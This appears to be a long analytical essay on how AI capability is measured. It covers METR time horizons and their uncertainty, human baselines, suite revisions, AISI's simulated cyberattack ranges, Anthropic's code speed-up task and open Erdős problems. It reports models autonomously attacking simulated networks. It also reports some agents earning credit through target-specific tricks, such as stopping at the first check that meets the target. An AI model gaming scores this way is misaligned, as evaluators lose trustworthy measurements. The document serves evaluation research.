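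All of these results lie within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR still considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistics. But nearly all of the changes lower the 50% estimate, which is a reason to think that 12 hours is too high as well as imprecise. The reductions overlap, so it would be wrong to add them up. For example, the correction for errors in human times takes 36% off the standard estimate but only 6% off the one with a common slope.

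### Rankings and growth rates

The measurements can still show something about progress despite such wide intervals, because the models attempt the same tasks. If the eight-hour tasks in the suite are unusually easy for AI, every capable model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratio between two models' horizons changes much less than either horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models solve.

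METR calculates each model's interval separately, so overlapping intervals do not show that two models are tied. To compare them, an evaluator should repeatedly draw a random set of tasks, use the same set for both models, and calculate the ratio of their horizons each time. METR expects only a modest gain in precision from this and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one.

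A model's ranking can also depend on the chosen success rate. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The logistic curve has only two parameters, so better results on long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon, even if the model is no worse at short tasks.

Growth rates are even less affected by these errors, provided that they cover a long period. If all horizons are too long by the same factor, the doubling time does not change. The horizon doubled nearly 12 times between GPT-2 in 2019 (2 seconds) and OpenAI's o3 in 2025 (110 minutes). If only o3's value were wrong by a factor of two, the total growth would be off by one doubling out of about 12.

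Over a short period, the same error can be as large as the growth. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had led two months earlier, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. Some errors also affect only the newest models, which distorts the trend directly. The regularisation mistake raised recent horizons more than older ones, which made progress look faster than it was. Human times for most of the longer tasks are only estimates, and METR acknowledges that a consistent error in them could have misled it about how much progress accelerated in 2025.

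Changing the tasks can also change the estimated growth rate. After METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, up from about threefold a year before 2024. In November, METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report by the news site The Information, says they used an updated suite with much longer tasks and again found a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. If that second-hand figure is right, the faster trend has held up on tasks the older suite lacked, which supports it better than any reanalysis of the old data could.

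### The other end of the scale

Weak models are just as hard to measure with difficult tasks. P(1 − P) is the same at 5% as at 95%, so tasks six doublings longer than the horizon are as uninformative as tasks six doublings shorter. A model that fails every task has no finite estimate on the low side. Most of METR's original tasks took people at least a minute, and models from before 2023 solved almost none of them. Kwa and colleagues therefore wrote 66 short tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. Some are multiple-choice questions that a model can guess correctly one time in four, which makes the very weakest models even harder to measure.

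An imprecise value at the bottom of the range matters less. METR notes that whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the long-run trend.

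## How to add harder tasks and set their difficulty

To extend a suite to harder tasks, an evaluator chooses tasks that the best model can't yet do, sets their difficulty, keeps some of the old tasks, runs older models on the new suite, and reports how much their results changed. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took its contractors eight hours or less. METR has since extended the suite twice. Time Horizon 1.1 enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and on 20 November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published results from TH2, an update with much longer tasks.

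### Choosing tasks beyond the best model

Writing and timing new tasks takes months, and models improve in the meantime. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, horizons double every four months, and the work takes eight months. If the trend holds, the best horizon will be about 64 hours when the suite is released. To cover two doublings on either side of that, the suite needs tasks of 16 to 256 hours, and 256 hours is more than six working weeks. If the longest task took only 32 hours, every task in the suite would be shorter than the best model's horizon at release.

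A task that every model fails may be hard or broken, and the models' scores can't show which. A person who completes it proves that it is possible, which is a good reason to have at least one person attempt every new task, even if the evaluator gets its difficulty from another source. Old tasks need checking too. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could get credit without doing the work.

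### What human baselines cost

Item response theory can estimate a task's difficulty from models' results only if some models solve it and others don't. If they all fail, the results show only that the task is hard. Estimating the difficulty of such a task therefore requires other data, and METR's method uses the time people need to complete it.

Suppose an evaluator wants 50 new 32-hour tasks with two human baselines for each. The baselines would take 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialist work, more than the 2,529 hours that went into the 800 or so baselines for METR's original suite. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed for skilled AI engineering, they would cost $480,000. Ten people working full time would need eight weeks. This is enough only if every attempt succeeds. If a third of the attempts fail after the full 32 hours, the evaluator has to pay for 150 attempts, or 4,800 hours.

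Assuming that the slope is 0.5, as earlier, and that the tasks are independent, these 50 tasks would be enough to estimate a 16-hour horizon to within a factor of 2.2 in either direction, though real intervals would be wider.

Two baselines per task is also fewer than METR has usually collected. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts about four attempts per task in Time Horizon 1.1. METR had no valid measurement of human time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. The gaps are concentrated among the long tasks. METR had measured human times for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in its first suite, but for only 5 of the 31 in Time Horizon 1.1.

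### Substitutes for a baseline

An expert can estimate the length of a 32-hour task in far less than 32 hours. Random errors in such estimates largely cancel over many tasks, but a shared bias does not, and it does the most harm when it affects only the long tasks. Suppose the best horizon really rises from 2 hours to 16 in a year, doubling every four months. If the two-hour tasks have measured times and experts guess twice the true length for the long ones, the horizon will seem to rise to 32 hours, doubling every three months.

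To detect this, the evaluator can have experts estimate how long tasks take that people have also completed, and compare the estimates with the measured times. If the estimates scatter around the measured times by a factor of two, five comparisons leave the average bias uncertain by a factor of about 1.8 either way, and twenty would reduce that to 1.4. Five measured long tasks are therefore too few to correct the estimates for the other 26 with any confidence.

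TH2 also depends on estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as tasks with far longer estimated human times and more open-ended tasks. The doubling time of about 3.6 months that press reports give for the November update is therefore only as accurate as those estimates.

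Public projects sometimes document very long pieces of work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR asked two of the most active contributors how much effort the improvements took, and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate it. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed. At that rate, the full 33-fold speedup would take about 5,600 hours, far more than anyone would pay a contractor to spend on one test item.

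METR calls the 16-hour figure very uncertain, and the agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring because neither timed anyone. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A public record mainly shows the ideas that worked, so estimates of effort based only on the published changes will probably be too low. Published solutions may also have been in a model's training data, so such projects are a better source of time estimates than of test tasks.

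*BRIDGE* (2026) predicts how long people would take on a task from how well models perform on it. It yields a doubling time of about six months, close to the seven that METR first found. The method can estimate task lengths for many existing benchmarks with little effort, but it is weakest on tasks no model has solved, where evaluators most need help, because there is little performance to predict from. It also assumes that human time and difficulty for AI have the same relationship on long tasks as on the shorter ones where that relationship has been checked.

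*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* proposes recording several attributes of each task, not just human time, and particularly recommends the combined cost of the people and AI that complete it together. This makes long tasks cheaper to measure, because people can use the tools they would use anyway. However, the cost of the same task falls as the tools improve, so evaluators would have to keep the AI system the same to compare difficulty across years.

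### When human time is a poor guide

Even a perfectly measured human time is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) therefore excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, the slope of the success curve was below 0.25 per doubling of human time. At a slope of 0.25, a model that solves 88% of one-hour tasks would solve 50% of 256-hour tasks. At 0.6, roughly the average for METR's original suite, its success rate would fall to 50% at ten hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks.

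On the software tasks, the relation between difficulty and human time is strong overall but uneven. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models and let the curve linking difficulty to human time bend to fit the data. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to lengthen its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On all 12 measures the researchers tried, the bent curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than a straight line did. Much of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their horizons moved outside METR's published intervals.

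Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight part of the curve to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. If a 200-hour task is mostly a succession of steps that models already do well, the curve could flatten again, and a modest improvement would raise the horizon from 30 hours to 200. The curve could also steepen, and progress would seem to stall. Once models begin to solve some of the new tasks, an evaluator can check this by estimating each task's difficulty from the results and plotting it against human time. Until then, a long horizon measured on new tasks reflects human working time and is only a loose measure of how much more capable the model has become.

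### Anchor items and old models

When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it kept 155 of its 170 original tasks and added 73. It changed 53 of the 155, but for 13 of those it revised only the human time. That leaves 115 tasks that are the same for a model in both versions and can serve as anchor items.

Anchor items help explain why a model's horizon has changed. If the model solves the same share of them as before, the change comes from the added or altered tasks, or from the revised human times. If it solves a different share, the test conditions have probably changed, or the difference is due to chance. When difficulties are estimated from models' results instead of human times, the anchors also put the old and new analyses on the same scale. If the anchors are 0.3 units harder on average in the new analysis, the analyst subtracts 0.3 from every new difficulty and ability estimate.

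Anchors are useful only if they are hard enough. A ten-second task that both GPT-5 and its successors always solve can't link those models. Old tasks have also had more time to leak. If newer models have learned some of the answers, they will do better on the anchors without being more capable, so anchors need regular checks for memorised solutions.

METR re-ran only 14 of the 33 models that had a horizon on the first suite. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, some needed major changes to the software around them, and some had been too far behind the leaders at release to affect the trend. An evaluator who expects to extend a suite should therefore run current models on candidate tasks while they are still available, even if the results seem predictable. These are the changes for seven of the models:

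| Model | Horizon on the first suite (minutes) | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The figures predate METR's correction of March 2026. With the added tasks, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell to 2.3 times the estimate.

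METR had also moved from its own test software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. On those tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes with Vivaria to 78 with Inspect. With Inspect, it rose to 121 minutes on the new suite, so changing the tasks had the larger effect. The software did not affect horizons consistently, since o3 got 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect when METR compared the two on the new suite. Without these extra runs, an evaluator could see only the combined increase of 29%, from 94 to 121 minutes.

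### How a new mix of tasks changes the trend

The table shows that weak models' horizons fell and strong models' horizons rose, which makes progress look faster. On the first suite, GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the original GPT-4, which is 4.7 doublings in 29 months, or one every 6.2 months. On Time Horizon 1.1, the ratio between the same two models was 61, or one doubling every 4.9 months.

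Changing the task suite shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. The second change raises estimated growth from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold. The estimate for models since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because METR reused the old estimates for the three earliest models.

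METR thinks that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. For example, if the added long tasks are neater than the old ones, with clear instructions and a quick way to check the work, strong models will solve more of them than the tasks' length would suggest, and the models' horizons will lengthen. The suite then measures progress on neater work. The trends from the old and new suites can both be right, but they describe different mixtures of tasks. METR acknowledges that it updated its pool without rigid selection criteria and that the update showed how important it is to define which tasks the suite should represent. It is safest to write this definition before anyone has seen how the new tasks affect the leading models' results.

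Evaluators should not compare results from different versions of a task suite. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the first suite and 1.5 times on the second. Dividing Opus 4.5's new figure by GPT-5's old one gives 2.3, a larger improvement than either suite shows. Evaluators should therefore publish both values for every model tested on both versions, and the trend under each. This matters even more for the November update. Its doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is close to the first suite's figure for the period since 2024 and longer than the second's, but that alone does not show that progress has slowed.

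### What errors in human times do to the result

METR treats the average time of the successful human attempts as exact. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, did the same because its author lacked the raw data and warned that this made the intervals too narrow. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published on 29 November 2026 by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), includes the uncertainty in human times in its horizon estimates. It accounts for tasks with few attempts, failed attempts, and tasks that no person completed.

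The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as one would expect if the errors are similar for short and long tasks.

The intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. If the errors in human times are independent of the other errors, this means they are a little over half as large as the other errors combined. They are this small because their random part averages out over many tasks.

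A systematic error in the human times doesn't average out. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling every human time doubles every horizon, so the results depend heavily on whom METR hired. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises METR for using a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The gap between kinds of people may be even larger. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that METR's lengths refer to a generally skilled programmer and that a specialist in the task's field might be as much as ten times faster. A 32-hour task would then take the specialist about three hours. Neither time is more correct, but a suite has to use the same kind of person for every task.

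Counting people's failed attempts when estimating task length raised time horizons by 28 to 47%. Suppose three people try a task, one finishes in four hours, and the other two give up after ten. METR's method gives a length of four hours, although a typical person would need more than ten. How much to lengthen the estimate depends on why people failed, because someone who submits a wrong answer may have had enough time. If the correction applied to Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would become 15 to 18 hours. Most of the corrections in METR's March 2026 note lowered the 12-hour figure, whereas this one would raise it, so it is harder to say whether 12 hours is too high.

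Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time as well and that ErnestScribbler could not test. If the people who attempted the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those who attempted the short ones, a task that should count as 16 hours would count as 8. The newest models' horizons would then be too short, and recent progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. An evaluator starting afresh can avoid the problem by having some of the same people attempt both short and long tasks.

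The 3,200 hours from the earlier example would cover either two baselines for each of 50 tasks or one for each of 100. If people's times typically differ by a factor of 2.3, the average of two baselines is typically off by a factor of 1.8. Over 50 tasks the errors largely cancel, and the average length is off by only about 9%. One baseline for each of 100 tasks would give the same 9%, but the extra tasks would narrow the interval for a 16-hour horizon from a factor of 2.2 to 1.8. However, somebody has to write those 50 extra tasks, and a task whose only baseline fails has no measured length. A reasonable compromise is to start with one baseline per task and add a second where the first fails or gives a surprising time.

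### Too few tasks at each length

A suite can also have few tasks in the middle of its difficulty range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, even without meaning to.

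The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but none of those that take two to four. METR put its time horizon at 59 minutes. The longer range had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that developers may have been cautious about training models in that field. If so, the horizon partly reflects limited training in cybersecurity.

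Chance could also explain the six failures. With METR's average slope of about 0.6, a model with a 59-minute horizon should solve about 29% of tasks in that range. If the six tasks were unrelated, it would fail all of them 13% of the time. Six tasks are too few to tell whether the curve or the model is at fault.

A commenter on the post argues that the horizons of the newest models do not depend on these tasks alone, because six years of earlier measurements and similar trends in other datasets support them. This is a good defence of the long-run growth rate, but a weaker one of any single model's figure or the pace over a single year. METR has not claimed much precision for single models either. Lee reports that METR researcher David Rein has publicly stressed how noisy the results are.

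Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, partly tested the criticism. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed, so the six failures had not distorted METR's estimate for that model much. GPT-5's horizon had been a little over two hours, in the range with few tasks, and it rose by 55%.

Covering every task length well would be very expensive. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 independent tasks, and METR fits one curve through all lengths partly so that it doesn't need that many at each. The 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 cover roughly 8 to 30 hours, or about 16 tasks for each doubling of length. That is more than twice as dense as the range criticised in 2025, but a success rate measured on 16 tasks still has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points each way.

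## How to use graded scores, open-ended goals and unsolved problems

Long tasks are expensive to write and to time, so an evaluator should learn more from each one than whether the model finished it. One way is to measure how far the model got. Another is to give it something it can keep improving indefinitely. Evaluators can also set problems that nobody has solved, which puts the top of the scale beyond anything people have managed.

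### Counting the steps of a long task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack on its own. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. The score is the number of steps the model completes. The best models get ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens.

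Until April 2026 no model had completed every step, so every model would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with any completion rate up to about 26%, and an evaluator could have concluded nothing more about any of the models. Counting the steps each model completed showed differences between them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, the best result before Mythos Preview.

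An average of 16 steps also suggested that a complete attack might come soon. Suppose every step has the same independent chance of success and an attempt ends at the first failure. A model that averages 16 steps then succeeds at each step about 95.3% of the time and would finish about 22% of its attempts. If its failure rate per step fell from 4.7% to 3.7%, it would finish 30%. But real steps differ in difficulty. A model that always gets stuck at step 17 also averages 16 steps but never finishes, so an evaluator should look at where the attempts stop as well as at the average.

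Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Most of its lead over Opus 4.6 comes from those three attempts, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18, little more than Opus 4.6's average. If the two models were equally good, all three finishes among the 20 attempts would come from the same model about one time in five. The step counts are somewhat stronger evidence of a difference. The standard deviation of Mythos Preview's attempts must have been about 7 steps or more. If Opus 4.6's attempts varied as much, the 6-step gap between their averages is at most about two standard errors, which is close to the usual threshold for a real difference.

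AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. GPT-5.5 matched the earlier Mythos Preview, which fits Epoch AI's view that the two were very close in cyber ability. Test results should include the exact model version, since two versions sold under one name can differ as much as two different models.

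A complete attempt gets the maximum score of 32, whether the model barely managed the last step or could have taken over a much harder network. The share of complete attempts can still show improvement for a while. If all steps are equally difficult, going from 3 complete attempts in 10 to 6 in 10 means that the failure rate per step fell from 3.7% to 1.6%. Once a model completes all ten attempts, that share can't rise either, and the result shows only that the model's completion rate is probably above 74%.

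Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still failed often enough on AISI's "The Last Ones" to leave some room for higher scores. The Decoder described both models as having saturated AISI's tests, which is fair for the suite of shorter pass-or-fail tasks, where Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

When a test's steps must be done in order, a model that gets stuck early can't show whether it could do the later ones. AISI has a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", that focuses on industrial control systems. The earlier Mythos Preview never finished it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The later version finished 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator can test the later steps directly by starting some attempts partway through, with the earlier steps already done.

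The score also counts every step equally, although some may take more work than others. If the last four steps take a person 8 of the 20 hours, a model that completes only the first 28 steps scores 88% but has done 60% of the work. If evaluators timed people on each step, they could instead report how many hours of human work the model completed.

AISI plans to add active defences to its networks because it expects that undefended ones will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. Models currently aren't penalised for actions that would set off security alerts. If alerts ended the attempt or deducted points, two models that can both complete all 32 steps could again get different scores.

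### Measuring how much a model improves something

Anthropic asks each new model to make the same piece of code, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The score is the speed-up over the starting code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

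A pass mark at 4x would have shown only that Mythos Preview passed and that Opus 4 typically did not. The open-ended score shows a much bigger change, but it does not show that Mythos Preview is 17 times as capable. A speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one, and it climbs very quickly once the new time is short. Suppose the starting code takes 100 seconds, and 98 of those are avoidable:

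| Seconds removed | Seconds left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 33 | 3x |
| 75 | 25 | 4x |
| 96 | 4 | 25x |
| 98 | 2 | 50x |

Cutting the first 96 seconds from a 100-second runtime gives a 25x speed-up, and cutting the next two doubles it to 50x. The speed-up is the same whether those two seconds come from one trivial fix or from the hardest work in the task.

The score also depends on the starting code. If Anthropic had started with code that was already four times faster, the same final program would have scored 13x instead of 52x. Anthropic therefore advises readers to compare models with one another, or with a person, on the same task rather than anchor on the absolute multiple. Mythos Preview's final code ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's, and this ratio would be the same for any starting code that led the two models to the same final programs.

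Scores are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling of speed equally. On this scale, 3x is 1.6 doublings, 4x is 2 and 52x is 5.7. Averaging the logarithms also reduces the effect of a single extreme score. Nine attempts at 10x and one at 430x have an ordinary average of 52x but a geometric mean of about 15x. A doubling of speed is still not a unit of ability, because later doublings are usually harder to find.

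For the same reason, nobody can convert 52x into human working time from Anthropic's figures. If each fourfold speedup took a person four to eight hours, a 52x speedup would take 11 to 23 hours. But a person who has used up the easy improvements might need far longer, or might never reach 52x. To find out, an evaluator would have to record how fast people's code runs after 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours of work.

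The scale also has a limit, because the hardware needs some minimum time to do the calculations the task requires. Nobody has established this minimum, but dividing the number of necessary operations by the hardware's top speed gives a rough estimate. As models get close to the minimum, their scores will bunch together, and an evaluator who doesn't know where it is could mistake this for a slowdown in AI progress.

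Some open-ended tasks have a maximum score. In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents were free to choose their own methods as they looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the result was no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant it matched the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, so a better agent could gain only three more points.

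Even a very large speed-up on the training-code task is evidence about only a narrow skill. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview superhuman at optimising steps within a clearly defined experiment. Yet Anthropic judged a later model, Claude Opus 5, "not close to substituting for" the company's research scientists and engineers. The training-code task comes with a goal and a measure of success, and choosing those is a large part of research.

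### Comparing what an improvement costs

A model that achieves a 1% improvement for $100 is more useful than one that achieves it for $10,000, but both get the same score if the evaluator reports only the improvement. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes the cost, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI and people achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more on smaller budgets, and people achieve more on larger ones.

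Let A(x) be the percentage improvement that an AI achieves with x dollars, including the cost of computing for its experiments. If people need c dollars for each 1%, they achieve x / c with the same money. The expenditure horizon is the budget above zero at which the two are equal:

A(x) = x / c, or x = c × A(x)

So the horizon is what people would have charged for the improvement that the AI has made by that point.

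For example, let c be $2,500 and let the AI's improvement be √x / 50. This curve rises quickly at first and then flattens.

| Budget | Improvement by the AI | Improvement by people |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| $625 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| $2,500 | 1% | 1% |
| $10,000 | 2% | 4% |

Setting √x / 50 equal to x / 2,500 gives √x = 50, so the horizon is $2,500. Running the AI four times for $2,500 each would not give the 4% that people achieve for $10,000. METR's explanation is that an AI finds only certain kinds of improvement, and the later runs find less because the earlier ones have already found most of those.

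The cheapest mix switches from the AI to people well before the expenditure horizon. In the example, once $625 has been spent on the AI, the next dollar buys as much from a person as from the AI. By then the AI has achieved 0.5%, for which people would have charged $1,250, so using it has saved $625. This cost saving, as METR calls it, is closer to the AI's economic value, but METR finds the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate.

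METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It had earlier estimated that each 1% improvement takes 16 hours of human work, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour, and it rounded this to $2,500. The 16-hour figure rests on two estimates. Contributors described six improvements that took about 140 hours and added up to 9.8%, or 14 hours for each 1%. Claude Opus 4.6, which judged the work from public records, estimated only about 10 hours for each 1%. METR then multiplied Claude's estimates by 1.58 to bring them into line with the contributors' accounts, so the two are not independent, and their later agreement is little evidence that either is right.

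The $2,500 figure also applies only to recent work. Early in the speedrun, a 1% improvement cost about $200, mostly because contributors could import techniques that others had already developed. METR therefore estimates that all 82 improvements took about 1,650 hours, rather than the 5,600 that the recent rate would imply.

METR tested six models, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds for training. Each model had 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. The harness logged the best result so far, and all six models seemed to make progress.

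For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, this progress was noise. Training times vary from run to run, and an agent that tries many useless changes will find some that look faster by luck. If the measured times have a standard deviation of 0.2%, the best of 100 changes that do nothing will look about 0.5% faster on average. When METR remeasured the two models' final programs, neither was faster than the starting code, so both models have an expenditure horizon of $0. Luck in the first set of measurements does not carry over to a second set, so an evaluator should always score the winning solution on new runs.

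The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. Some of these gains came from tricks that worked only for the exact target, such as stopping training at the first check that met it. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the gain from GPT-5.5. Counting only those changes would cut the two models' horizons to very roughly $2,000 and $1,200.

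The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work, as METR's own check shows:

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR describes the ranking as roughly the same in all three cases, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at $1,000. Dividing each horizon by the human cost gives the improvement at the crossing point. For Opus 4.8, the improvement is 1.3% in the middle row and 1.4% in the bottom row, so the fourfold rise in its horizon between those rows comes almost entirely from the change in the price of human work. The improvement is therefore the more stable number to report.

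The $14,400 also exceeds the $10,000 that METR allowed for a run. An agent can keep its best solution, so spending more can't make its result worse. If the measured improvement is real, $14,400 is a lower bound, and the agent might have found more in a longer run.

In other ways the horizons may be too low. METR's setup probably wasted money, since experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, although METR doubts that a cheaper setup would change the horizons much. The starting record also included some changes made by AI, which left fewer easy improvements to find. But the developers have not disclosed whether they train their models on this contest. If they do, the results exaggerate how well the models would do on a problem that is new to them.

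The expenditure horizon has no fixed maximum, but it no longer exists if the AI makes progress at a lower cost than people at every budget. For example, if an AI always achieves 1% for every $2,000 and people need $2,500, the two lines cross only at zero. An evaluator can then report the AI's cost per 1% and compare it directly with the human cost. The method also requires problems on which progress is fairly steady. If people typically work for months and then make one large advance, no single cost per 1% describes their progress.

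### Setting problems that nobody has solved

GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have known answers. FrontierMath Erdős instead consists of 68 conjectures that were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester chose them from his public online catalogue of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. He looked for the problems that seemed most difficult and interesting, and included only those whose solution would be worthy of a high-level journal if a person had found it.

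There is no answer to compare against, so a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A separate program called Comparator then confirms that the model proved the original statement, without changing a definition or assuming the result, and rechecks the whole proof. This makes a false success very unlikely, provided that the Lean statement means the same as the conjecture. Volunteers and Google had already written 50 of the 68 statements, and AI wrote the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that they may contain errors and says the institute was still looking for expert reviewers.

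Epoch AI has another set of unsolved problems in which each answer is an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, and a purpose-built program checks whether it has the required properties. The model does not have to write a formal proof, but most open problems ask for a proof rather than an object. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems in its set have no solution, because the required object does not exist. By contrast, a false conjecture stated in Lean is still a usable item, because the model can disprove it. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

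In the official run, each of five models made one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it cost $405. The attempt went over the limit because the harness calculated its spending at the prices of an older, cheaper model.

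Zeros are common on this test partly because Bloom chose difficult problems, and partly because a model gets no credit for anything less than a complete formal proof. A correct argument can take a lot of work to write in Lean, so a model might find a solution and still score zero. When an OpenAI model solved another famous Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

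Scores this low are weak evidence of differences between models. A model that solves none of 68 problems might have a success rate of up to about 4% on problems like these, and Astra's rate could be from about 0.4% to 10%. Astra and each of the other models differ on only two problems, and when two equally good models differ on two problems, there is a 50% chance that the same model solved both.

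Repeated attempts on the two problems that Astra solved are much better evidence. Astra solved one in 6 of 6 attempts and the other in 4 of 4, and all ten solutions cost less than $300. If the other four models had been equally reliable, it is very unlikely that they would all have failed both. Repeating attempts helps here because the question is whether one model can do something that another can't.

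Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts, some with bigger budgets, and across all of them Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures. That cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The average cost per solved conjecture rose from about $10,000 to at least $44,000. Astra solved more conjectures with more spending, but the attempts varied in budget and setup, so they don't measure how the number of solutions grows with spending.

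Nobody can know in advance how hard an unsolved problem is. Its age and the number of people who have tried it are only rough guides. The conjecture that Astra disproved for $405 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest that Erdős left open. One of the two official solutions cost as little as $47 in a repeated attempt. For 56 of the conjectures that Astra never solved, all 172 attempts failed. Solving them may take a little more money or a completely new idea, and some could be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's basic axioms. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the selection is subjective and that some of the problems may have surprisingly simple solutions.

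Epoch AI's public record shows that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. The 3% score in August estimated what the models of the time could do in one $300 attempt, so it was a poor guide to what a larger effort could achieve within weeks.

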